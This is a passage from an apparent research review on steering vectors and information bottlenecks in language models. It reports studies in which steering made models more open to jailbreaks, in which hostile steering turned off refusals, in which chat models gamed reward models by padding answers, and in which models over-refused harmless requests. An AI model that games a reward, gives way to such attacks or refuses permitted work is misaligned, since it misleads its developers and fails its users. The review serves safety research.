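Steerability depended more on the behaviour and its data than on the model. Across the 40 sets, Tan and colleagues found that the two models' steerability on familiar prompts had a rank correlation of 0.77. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for differences between the data sets. They steered the Llama 2 model at layer 13 on 36 of the same sets, using 250 pairs of examples to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. The effect reversed on about a third of all questions,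 and on between 3% and 50% of the questions in a single set.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues built each vector in seven ways, using different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but performed about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, reports that between 29% and 43% of effects reversed, depending on the type of prompt. Even in the six easiest sets, at least 9.5% reversed.

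Agreement among the differences between paired examples did predict reliability. Sets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals. For example, if two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, because most of each difference lies in a direction that the steering vector does not contain.

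The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups of examples. Braun projected every hidden state onto the line through the two group averages and calculated the discriminability index:

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / √(average of the two variances)

Suppose examples with the behaviour average 1 and examples without it average −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.25, d′ is 8 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and many examples without the behaviour lie beyond the average for examples with it. Steering tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals when d′ was higher.

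In the sets that steered badly, two standard linear classifiers still found directions that separated the groups with little or no overlap. This is weak evidence that layer 13 represents these behaviours clearly and that averaging picks the wrong direction, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 hidden states they were trained on. Each state has 4,096 coordinates, and in a space that large a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of 500. Braun's own explanation is that a single direction approximates these behaviours poorly.

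High agreement between the differences does not make a vector reliable either. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, and ten pairs then gave nearly the same vector as 500. Yet these vectors reversed about as often as vectors made without the instruction. If every positive example contains much the same instruction, all the differences share a component that represents it, and that component may not drive the behaviour on prompts without the instruction.

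### A coherent direction is different from a compressed layer

Neither agreement nor separation measures compression. The next table shows the hidden states of two examples at two invented layers, before and after the model displays some behaviour.

| Layer | Without the behaviour | With the behaviour | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 5) and (5, 0) | (1, 6) and (6, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
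| B | (10, 0) and (20, 0) | (11, 0) and (19, 0) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) |

The four states in layer A spread almost evenly over two directions, with a matrix-based entropy of 0.97 bits out of a possible 1. The differences agree perfectly, so a steering vector of (1, 1) suits both examples. In layer B, all the states lie on one line and the entropy is zero, but the differences cancel when averaged, leaving no steering vector.

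The compression valley in real models is even less informative about agreement. It comes mostly from a massive activation on the first token, while these studies take their steering vectors from the answer token near the end of the prompt.

Compression in the middle layers could still help indirectly, by removing surface detail that would make the differences vary. But the two texts in each standard pair are identical except for the answer, so subtraction already cancels much of that detail. The study also covers only layer 13, so it cannot show whether agreement is highest there.

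LayerNavigator, which chooses layers using nearly the same two properties, did only slightly better than a random choice. TopoSteer, which favours layers where the differences vary more, did slightly better still. On this rough check, the two properties seem more useful for predicting which behaviours an operator can steer than for choosing the layer.

Tan and colleagues point out that for a steering vector to work on very different prompts, the same direction must also have the same meaning in distant parts of the space of hidden states. A vector can work on a narrow group of prompts even if the model has no general direction for the behaviour, because any smooth function is nearly linear within a small enough region. Whether a direction keeps its meaning across the space is a separate question from how much of the space the states fill.

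### Side effects that appear only under shift

A vector can also cause harm on new inputs even when it keeps its intended effect. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III studied over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it sounds dangerous. They applied five steering methods to four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using separate validation prompts to choose the intervention's strength and position.

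The intended effect generalized well. With four of the five methods, Qwen2.5-7B answered between 91% and 94% of such requests, up from 84%. On a harder benchmark that wasn't used to build the vectors, it answered between 86% and 90%, up from 52%. Scores for general knowledge and maths mostly changed little, and the models still refused most plainly worded harmful requests.

When the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, however, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though Goyal and Daumé III had included examples of correct refusals to protect that behaviour. The methods that most reduced over-refusal often weakened safety the most.

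They looked for the reason at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B (71% depth), close to the layers where Raj found steering strongest in that model. A jailbreak moved the hidden state of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests. A vector that increases compliance with apparently harmless requests then also increases compliance with the disguised request.

This is direct evidence against the premise that such layers track what a text asks for regardless of how the user words it. The evidence is limited because the analysis shows only the two directions in which the states vary most, and another direction might still separate the disguised requests from harmless ones.

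### Side effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of side effects in *SteeringSafety*. They steered refusal, hallucination and bias with five methods and tested each steered model on 18 data sets. The main comparison covered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each method, they searched layers from 25% to 80% depth and chose the layer and strength with the best effect on validation data. They ruled out settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

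They summarize the side effects as

side effect = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

over all the data sets outside the target behaviour. If three scores change by +6, −8 and 0 points, the side effect is 5.8 points, whereas a simple average would be −0.7 because gains and losses would cancel.

Side effects on reasoning scores were below 2 points in every case. Side effects on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, and on moral and political judgments both exceeded 10 points in Llama and were about 5 points in the other two models. An operator who checks a steered model only on knowledge and maths would miss most of these side effects.

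Some of the changes had no obvious connection to the target. Steering Gemma to contradict its source text less often made it agree more with left-leaning opinions, and the same intervention moved Llama to the right. Two methods that both reduced unsupported claims in Llama had opposite effects on how often it contradicted a source. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models store many features in overlapping directions, so that changing one feature disturbs others.

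The intended effects were often modest. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Steering against unsupported claims worked in Llama but had almost no effect in Gemma or Qwen.

Siu and colleagues did not test vectors that increase refusal, because earlier work had found that these make a model refuse everything. That finding matters for the experiments in which an English refusal vector reduced compliance in a dozen other languages. Refusing more harmful prompts would improve safety only if the model still answered harmless prompts in those languages.

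One remedy is conditional steering, in which the system compares the prompt's hidden state with a reference vector and intervenes only if the two are similar enough. This usually reduced side effects without weakening the intended effect. It worked poorly for bias, where the test prompts looked so much like ordinary instructions that the system intervened too often. The condition is a kind of probe, so it can fail under distribution shift as other probes can.

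Siu and colleagues did not compare side effects between layers. In Raj's sweep, steering disturbed other behaviours most at the depth where it was strongest, so moving to the best layer could make side effects worse.

### Correcting a vector without changing its layer

An operator can sometimes remove much of a steering vector's harm to safety by modifying the vector itself. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Adding these vectors made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks on average, even though none of the vectors targets refusal.

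Li and Kasneci searched for a direction r, of length 1, whose removal would restore the model's refusals:

new v = v − (r · v) · r

They then rescaled the new vector to its original length. The search used gradient descent under two limits. The model's output had to stay close to what the original vector produced on prompts that bring out the target behaviour, and refusals were not supposed to increase on harmless prompts. If a candidate exceeded a limit, the algorithm gave that limit more weight.

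In Qwen2.5-14B, jailbreaks succeeded on average 9% of the time without steering, 27% with the original vectors and 7.5% with the corrected ones. The correction also worked against attack types that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search. The corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in this model and slightly more than 100% in the other two. On prompts chosen to be borderline, false refusals rose by at most about four percentage points.

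A simpler correction, which removed the standard refusal direction from each vector, was much less effective, reducing the rate only to 19% in the same model. The harmful part of a vector therefore differs from that direction, and finding it took training data and a search.

These conditions are favourable because Li and Kasneci chose the three behaviours that steer most reliably. But they used the same layer throughout, so the whole improvement came from changing the vector's direction.

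### Steering or an instruction?

The simplest alternative to steering is to tell the model what to do. In the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared the two on 500 concepts per layer in two Gemma-2 models. Most of the concepts were narrow, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model had to work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. For steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half.

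The next table gives mean scores out of 2, which combine the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. ReFT-r1, the benchmark's own method, trains a vector both to detect the concept and to produce text that contains it.

| Method | 2B model, layer 10 (38%) | 2B model, layer 20 (77%) | 9B model, layer 20 (48%) | 9B model, layer 31 (74%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
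| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 vector | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Probe weights as vector | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Prompting scored almost four times as high as steering with the usual difference-of-averages vector. Its lead was larger in the larger model, which presumably follows instructions better, while the scores for steering barely changed. In the smaller model, the ReFT-r1 vector scored close to prompting, so part of the gap is due to how researchers usually build vectors.

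In the benchmark, steering worked worse at about 75% depth than at 38% or 48%. Each layer had its own list of concepts, but the lists were about equally difficult, since prompting, which does not involve a layer, scored nearly the same on both in each model. Only two layers per model were tested, so the results can't establish the depth at which steering works best.

The difference of averages detected concepts almost equally well at both depths, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96. Detection accuracy again did not predict steering performance. The weights of a trained probe detected concepts about as accurately as the difference of averages but made much worse steering vectors.

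Goyal and Daumé III criticize the benchmark's task because it rewards a model for mentioning a concept even where it makes no sense. The task may also favour prompting, since it is easier to name a bridge in an instruction than to specify a general tone or style.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested properties of this broader kind by steering the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The source texts were chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in the smaller models and about equal control in the larger ones.

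For example, news summaries from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 with α = 1 and to 0.79 with α = 2. However, prompting was better than steering at making the text more complex.

Steering gave more control, but in every model it lowered the quality of the summaries when α was above 2 or below −2. Prompting hardly affected quality. At first the steered models made up facts that fit the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Larger models could be steered more strongly before this happened.

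Combining steering with prompting gave the best balance between effect and damage. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed an α of about 1.5 to move the average sentiment to 0.5, but with a matching instruction in the prompt, an α of 0.5 was enough. A good prompt therefore allows weaker steering, which does less damage.

The summarization study tested steering differently from AxBench, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. AxBench tailored its prompts to each concept and combined control and quality in one score, which penalizes strong steering. The summarization study used fixed instructions and reported control and quality separately. It also steered at middle-to-late layers by convention, without searching for the best layer, so steering might have done better at a different one.

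Neither comparison includes users who try to defeat the intervention, which is where steering might have its clearest advantage. A user can contradict an instruction in the prompt but can't remove a vector that the operator adds during the computation. Tan and colleagues cite an early result by Zou and colleagues in which steering withstood adversarial prompts that could defeat prompting and fine-tuning. The jailbreak results for over-refusal show that steering doesn't always withstand such prompts. The operator controls the vector, but the user still influences the hidden state it is added to.

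### Interventions on the output

At the other end of the model, an operator can change the scores of the next tokens or check the finished text. Changing the scores is closely related to steering at the last layer. If U is the unembedding matrix and h is the final hidden state, then adding a steering vector gives

U · (h + αv) = U · h + α · (U · v)

apart from a rescaling step that many models apply first. U · v is a fixed list with one number per token, so the vector adds the same amount to a given token's score in every context. Suppose "I" has a score of 1 and "Sure" has a score of 2, and the model is choosing only between them. The probability of "I" is 27%. If the operator adds 2 to its score, the probability rises to 73%.

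This kind of control is precise but tied to particular words. For example, the last-layer vector worked mainly by favouring "To". A vector at an earlier layer can have different effects in different contexts, because the remaining layers process it together with the rest of the hidden state. This lets a vector work across languages, but it also makes its side effects harder to predict.

A filter checks the complete answer and blocks it if it appears harmful, so unlike steering, it does not depend on the model's hidden states. It can catch a harmful answer however the user got the model to produce it, as long as it detects the harmful content. But it can only withhold an answer, whereas steering can in principle lead the model to write a better one.

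Direct comparisons between steering and output-level methods are missing. AxBench includes no output-level method, and Braun and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with methods that change how a model selects its words. The existing evidence supports trying a prompt before a steering vector, but it isn't enough to rank steering against a good output filter.

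## Models given a bottleneck on purpose

Researchers can build compression into a model, vary its strength and measure what changes. This can isolate the effect of compression better than comparing layers or removing the massive activation, because much else changes with depth and removing the activation also affects attention.

### The variational information bottleneck

The bottleneck objective requires the mutual information between an input and its code, which is rarely possible to calculate for something as complex as an image. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with a quantity that ordinary training can minimize. Their method has four steps:

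1. An encoder network reads the input x. Instead of a fixed vector, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code z.
2. For each coordinate, the method draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and sets z = μ + σ · ε.
3. A decoder network predicts the label y from z alone.
4. Training penalizes the encoder for the distance between its distribution for z and a fixed distribution that is the same for every input, here a standard normal.

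The loss is the average over all training examples of

−log q(y|z) + β · KL[ p(z|x), r(z) ]

Here q(y|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct label, p(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the code, and r(z) is the fixed distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The average penalty is at least I(X;Z), so a low penalty guarantees a compressed code. A larger β means more compression here, but less in the original bottleneck objective.

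With a standard normal as the fixed distribution, each coordinate adds this many nats to the penalty:

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Suppose half of all requests are harmful and the code has a single coordinate. The encoder gives harmful requests a mean of 1 and harmless ones a mean of −1. The table shows the loss for three amounts of noise and for an encoder that ignores the request.

| Means | σ | Penalty | Prediction loss | Total, β = 0.01 | Total, β = 0.1 | Total, β = 1 |
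|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 2.31 |

The most precise code has the lowest total at β = 0.01, and a noisier one does at β = 0.1. At β = 1, a code that ignores the request has the lowest total, so training would erase even the information about whether the request is harmful. A second coordinate for the language of the request would become pure noise at any β above zero, because it would add to the penalty without helping to predict the label.

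### Early robustness results

Alemi and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits. With β = 0.001, the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. With β above about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because the code held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

For ImageNet, "Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" trained a new classifier with a bottleneck on the second-to-last layer of an existing network. At β = 0.01, it reached 80.1% accuracy with about 45 bits per image. At β = 0, the bottleneck kept more than 10,000 bits per image, but accuracy was only 78.9%. The original network scored 80.4%, so the bottleneck at β = 0.01 discarded a great deal of detail while losing only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

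They also tested adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a wrong label. They tried to make the networks label 30 images as soccer balls. This always worked on networks without a bottleneck, but it failed for 13 of the images on the network with a bottleneck. The changes also had to be almost seven times as large as for a comparable network without a bottleneck. Even so, all 30 attacks made the bottlenecked network give some wrong label.

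Later tests cast doubt on the robustness. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021), which Alemi co-wrote, repeated the digit experiment. One attack could change every pixel by up to half the brightness range. That is enough to turn every image the same grey, which would leave any classifier guessing, with 10% accuracy. The bottlenecked networks scored well above 10%, so the attack must have missed changes that would have fooled them.

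With a smaller limit on the changes, a stronger attack that restarted from many random points drove the bottlenecked networks' accuracy to zero. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck had mostly made successful attacks harder to find, because these attacks follow the slope of the loss, which was nearly flat around many images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks scored zero against the strongest combination of attacks. The best bottlenecked network scored 15.8%, but results varied so much between training runs that the researchers considered the evidence inconclusive.

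They also built a small problem with two features. The sign of the first feature always gives the correct label, and its value can be as large as 10. The second feature lies between −1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature, which takes one bit. The trained classifier used both features, so an attacker could fool it by shifting the second by 1. Training did not find the robust solution, even though the bottleneck objective favoured it. In the earlier shortcut example, the objective itself favoured the fragile feature.

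### Bottlenecks against reward hacking

Developers often train chat models with the help of a reward model, a network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns scores r that predict their choices:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The developers then train the chat model to write answers with high scores. In reward hacking, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. For example, people tend to prefer detailed answers, which are usually longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The chat model then learns to pad its answers.

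*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a variational bottleneck to a reward model. The model's final layer outputs the means and standard deviations of a code, and a small network converts the code into a score, so the bottleneck is at the output end of the model. The bottleneck worked best with 128 coordinates and β = 0.1.

Miao and colleagues ran a simulation in which a larger reward model replaced human judges, so they could measure the true quality of the answers. In one version, they also mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. With a standard reward model, the learned score rose while true quality fell, but with the bottleneck both kept rising, even with the wrong labels. The bottleneck's results also held up better when the chat model trained on prompts from a different data set.

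They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers from training with the bottleneck and how often it preferred the alternative; the rest were ties. The last column adds a penalty for moving too far from the chat model's original behaviour, a standard remedy for reward hacking.

| Test prompts | Against a standard reward model | Against a standard reward model with the penalty |
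|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (familiar) | 54.5% to 12.0% | 49.0% to 19.5% |
| Harmlessness (familiar) | 54.2% to 13.3% | 44.3% to 11.4% |
| AlpacaFarm (unfamiliar) | 45.1% to 23.5% | 38.5% to 26.3% |

The version with the bottleneck did better in every comparison, but its lead was about half as large on unfamiliar prompts. By contrast, the reward models themselves were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons with or without the bottleneck, but the bottlenecked one was clearly more accurate on two unfamiliar benchmarks. The bottleneck therefore seems to improve generalization, though not equally on every measure.

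Chat models trained with the bottleneck also wrote much shorter answers on a dozen data sets, and in example conversations they refused fewer harmless requests. Miao and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information such as length. The evidence is indirect, because a reward model can stop rewarding length while its compressed code still records it.

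The compact code also helped reveal answers that exploited the reward model. Most of these lay far from the chat model's earlier answers in the code, whereas outliers in a standard reward model were a less reliable sign of exploitation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern with four language models and 15 data sets in a follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They measured each answer's distance from the average of the earlier answers, allowing for how widely those answers varied in each direction, and penalized large distances during training. Compression can therefore help developers notice unusual outputs, regardless of its effect on steering.

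### What the bottleneck removes

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla (2026) studied what compression removes in bottlenecked reward models. They trained the reward models on safety preferences, with several values of β. They then trained one sparse autoencoder on the representations just before the bottleneck and another on those just after it, and compared the features each one found.

*SAFER* (2025) uses this tool to identify safety features in a reward model. It compares how active each feature is for the preferred and the rejected answer, selects the features with the largest differences, and has GPT-4o rate how relevant they are to safety.

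The spurious features disappeared after the bottleneck, but the features relevant to safety also became weaker. Liu and Shukla also tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety. The standard reward model scored higher on average than the bottlenecked model with the best β. Liu and Shukla describe the bottlenecked models as "hyper-specialized safety auditors" that are worse at judging answers in general.

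The weakening of the safety features is hard to interpret on its own. The penalty grows with μ², so it shrinks every feature, including those that remain fully readable. Means of 2 and −2 with σ = 1 separate harmful from harmless requests exactly as well as means of 1 and −1 with σ = 0.5, but the penalty is 2.0 nats instead of 0.82. A feature can therefore become less active without losing any information. The finding that spurious features disappeared completely also depends on the autoencoders, because the second one may have missed some that the code still contains. The lower RewardBench average is better evidence that compression made the model worse.

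That drawback makes sense given the training data. If the training comparisons are about safety, the preferred answer rarely depends on whether a proof is correct, so encoding correctness raises the penalty without improving the predictions much. The bottleneck then discards that information as it would any irrelevant detail. The gains in the *InfoRM* experiments fit this explanation, since those reward models were trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and most of the tests used similar conversations.

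More compression can also favour a shortcut over the property developers care about. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a high-complexity process and shortcuts as the use of low-complexity correlations. If that is right, a penalty on information puts reasoning at a disadvantage. Suppose a reward model can judge answers by their length or by checking their reasoning, and using both does no better than checking the reasoning alone. The penalty could still lead the model to judge by length, because length is simpler to use.

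| What the code keeps | Penalty | Reduction in prediction loss | Net gain, β = 0.01 | Net gain, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

The code keeps the quality of the reasoning at β = 0.01 but only the length at β = 0.1. The bottleneck removes a shortcut only when the shortcut predicts too little for the space it takes up in the code. Length apparently met this condition in the *InfoRM* experiments, since the bottleneck reduced the preference for long answers.

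Some researchers therefore target specific biases instead of compressing everything. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) contrasts its method, which targets named biases such as length, with the general compression in *InfoRM*. *One Bias After Another* (2026) presents a way to correct a trained reward model's internal representations using few labelled examples. The correction reduced the targeted biases without making the reward model worse overall, and it generalized to new data. But it only handles simple biases that come from spurious correlations, and someone has to identify each bias first. Concept ablation fine-tuning has the same advantage and limitation.

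### A narrow layer inside a language model

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) inserted a narrow layer into chat models to protect them against hostile steering, in which someone with access to a model's internals uses a steering vector to turn off its refusals. They argue that hidden states with many coordinates make such attacks easier, because large models tend to represent abstract concepts along single directions.

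Their narrow layer replaces each hidden state h with

new h = f(h · W₁ · W₂)

where W₁ reduces the state to K coordinates, W₂ expands it to its original width, and f is a non-linear function. There is no added noise and no penalty, so this limits the number of directions rather than the number of bits.

Teo and colleagues put the narrow layer directly after the first transformer layer. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused. The last three columns show refusals when the models were under attack.

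| Model | Original, no attack | Original | Fine-tuned only | Fine-tuned with narrow layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 3% | 55% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 92% | 41% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen2 7B | 99% | 11% | 8% | 23% |

The defence nearly restored refusals in Llama, helped a great deal in Gemma and did little in Qwen. The attack also makes models refuse harmless requests, and the narrow layer only partly prevented this. Under attack, Llama refused all 100 harmless requests without the narrow layer and 30 with it.

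Its effect on other abilities also varied between models. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 24% to 21% in Llama and from 51% to 45% in Gemma. Qwen gained the least protection and lost the most ability, with its maths accuracy falling from 82% to 28% and its score for writing database queries from 97 to 14.

The protection was specific to steering. An attack that searches for a harmful prompt instead of altering the hidden states succeeded in 42% of cases against the original Llama model and 43% against the model with the narrow layer. Teo and colleagues also tested random projections inside the attention parts of many layers. These protected all three models well against steering, but the Llama model then solved only 2% of the maths problems, and the prompt-based attack succeeded more often, in 53% of cases.

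The theoretical explanation is weaker than the results for Llama. It relies on an upper bound on how flexibly linear classifiers can separate N examples with D coordinates each. This bound grows with √(D/N). The paper gives two values of K for Llama, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. The bound falls by only 29% with K = 2,048, the value given with the results, but by 87.5% with K = 64, the value in the list of training settings.

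A smaller Qwen2 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, is a problem for the explanation because having few coordinates was evidently not enough to protect it. Its hidden states are narrower and represent safety less clearly along a single direction, yet the attack reduced its refusal rate to 1%. Inserting the narrow layer raised the rate to 11%, but fine-tuning alone raised it to 19%.

### The position of the narrow layer

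Teo and colleagues also compared eight positions for the narrow layer in the 32-layer Llama model, keeping the width and training the same. The table shows refusals under attack.

| Narrow layer placed after | Depth | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3% | 95% | 30% |
| Layer 4 | 13% | 91% | 75% |
| Layer 11 | 34% | 67% | 78% |
| Layer 16 | 50% | 63% | 96% |
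| Layer 21 | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Layer 26 | 81% | 50% | 96% |
| Layer 31 | 97% | 57% | 98% |
| Layer 32 | 100% | 45% | 97% |

Fine-tuning without a narrow layer gave 55% and 99%, so a narrow layer in the middle of the model added very little. Teo and colleagues suggest that later hidden states contain more complex information, which a narrow layer would destroy. An early narrow layer also leaves the model more layers in which to adapt.

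This is evidence against a special benefit from compressing the middle of a model, at least for this purpose. It also shows a problem with the argument for steering at compressed layers, because the narrow layer protected Llama by making it harder to steer. After the change, linear probes were worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in Llama and Gemma, and slightly worse in Qwen. The same change would probably weaken a refusal vector that an operator added for safety, because that vector also needs a consistent direction for harmfulness.

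A different kind of compression might have the opposite effect. A variational bottleneck that predicted harmfulness across many languages could remove information about the language and leave harmfulness along one clear direction, which would be well suited to steering. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one language model with different values of β at a middle layer, then compare how much of a steering vector's effect at that layer carries over to unfamiliar inputs. The existing experiments put the bottleneck near the output and measured predictions or scores, so they don't answer this question.
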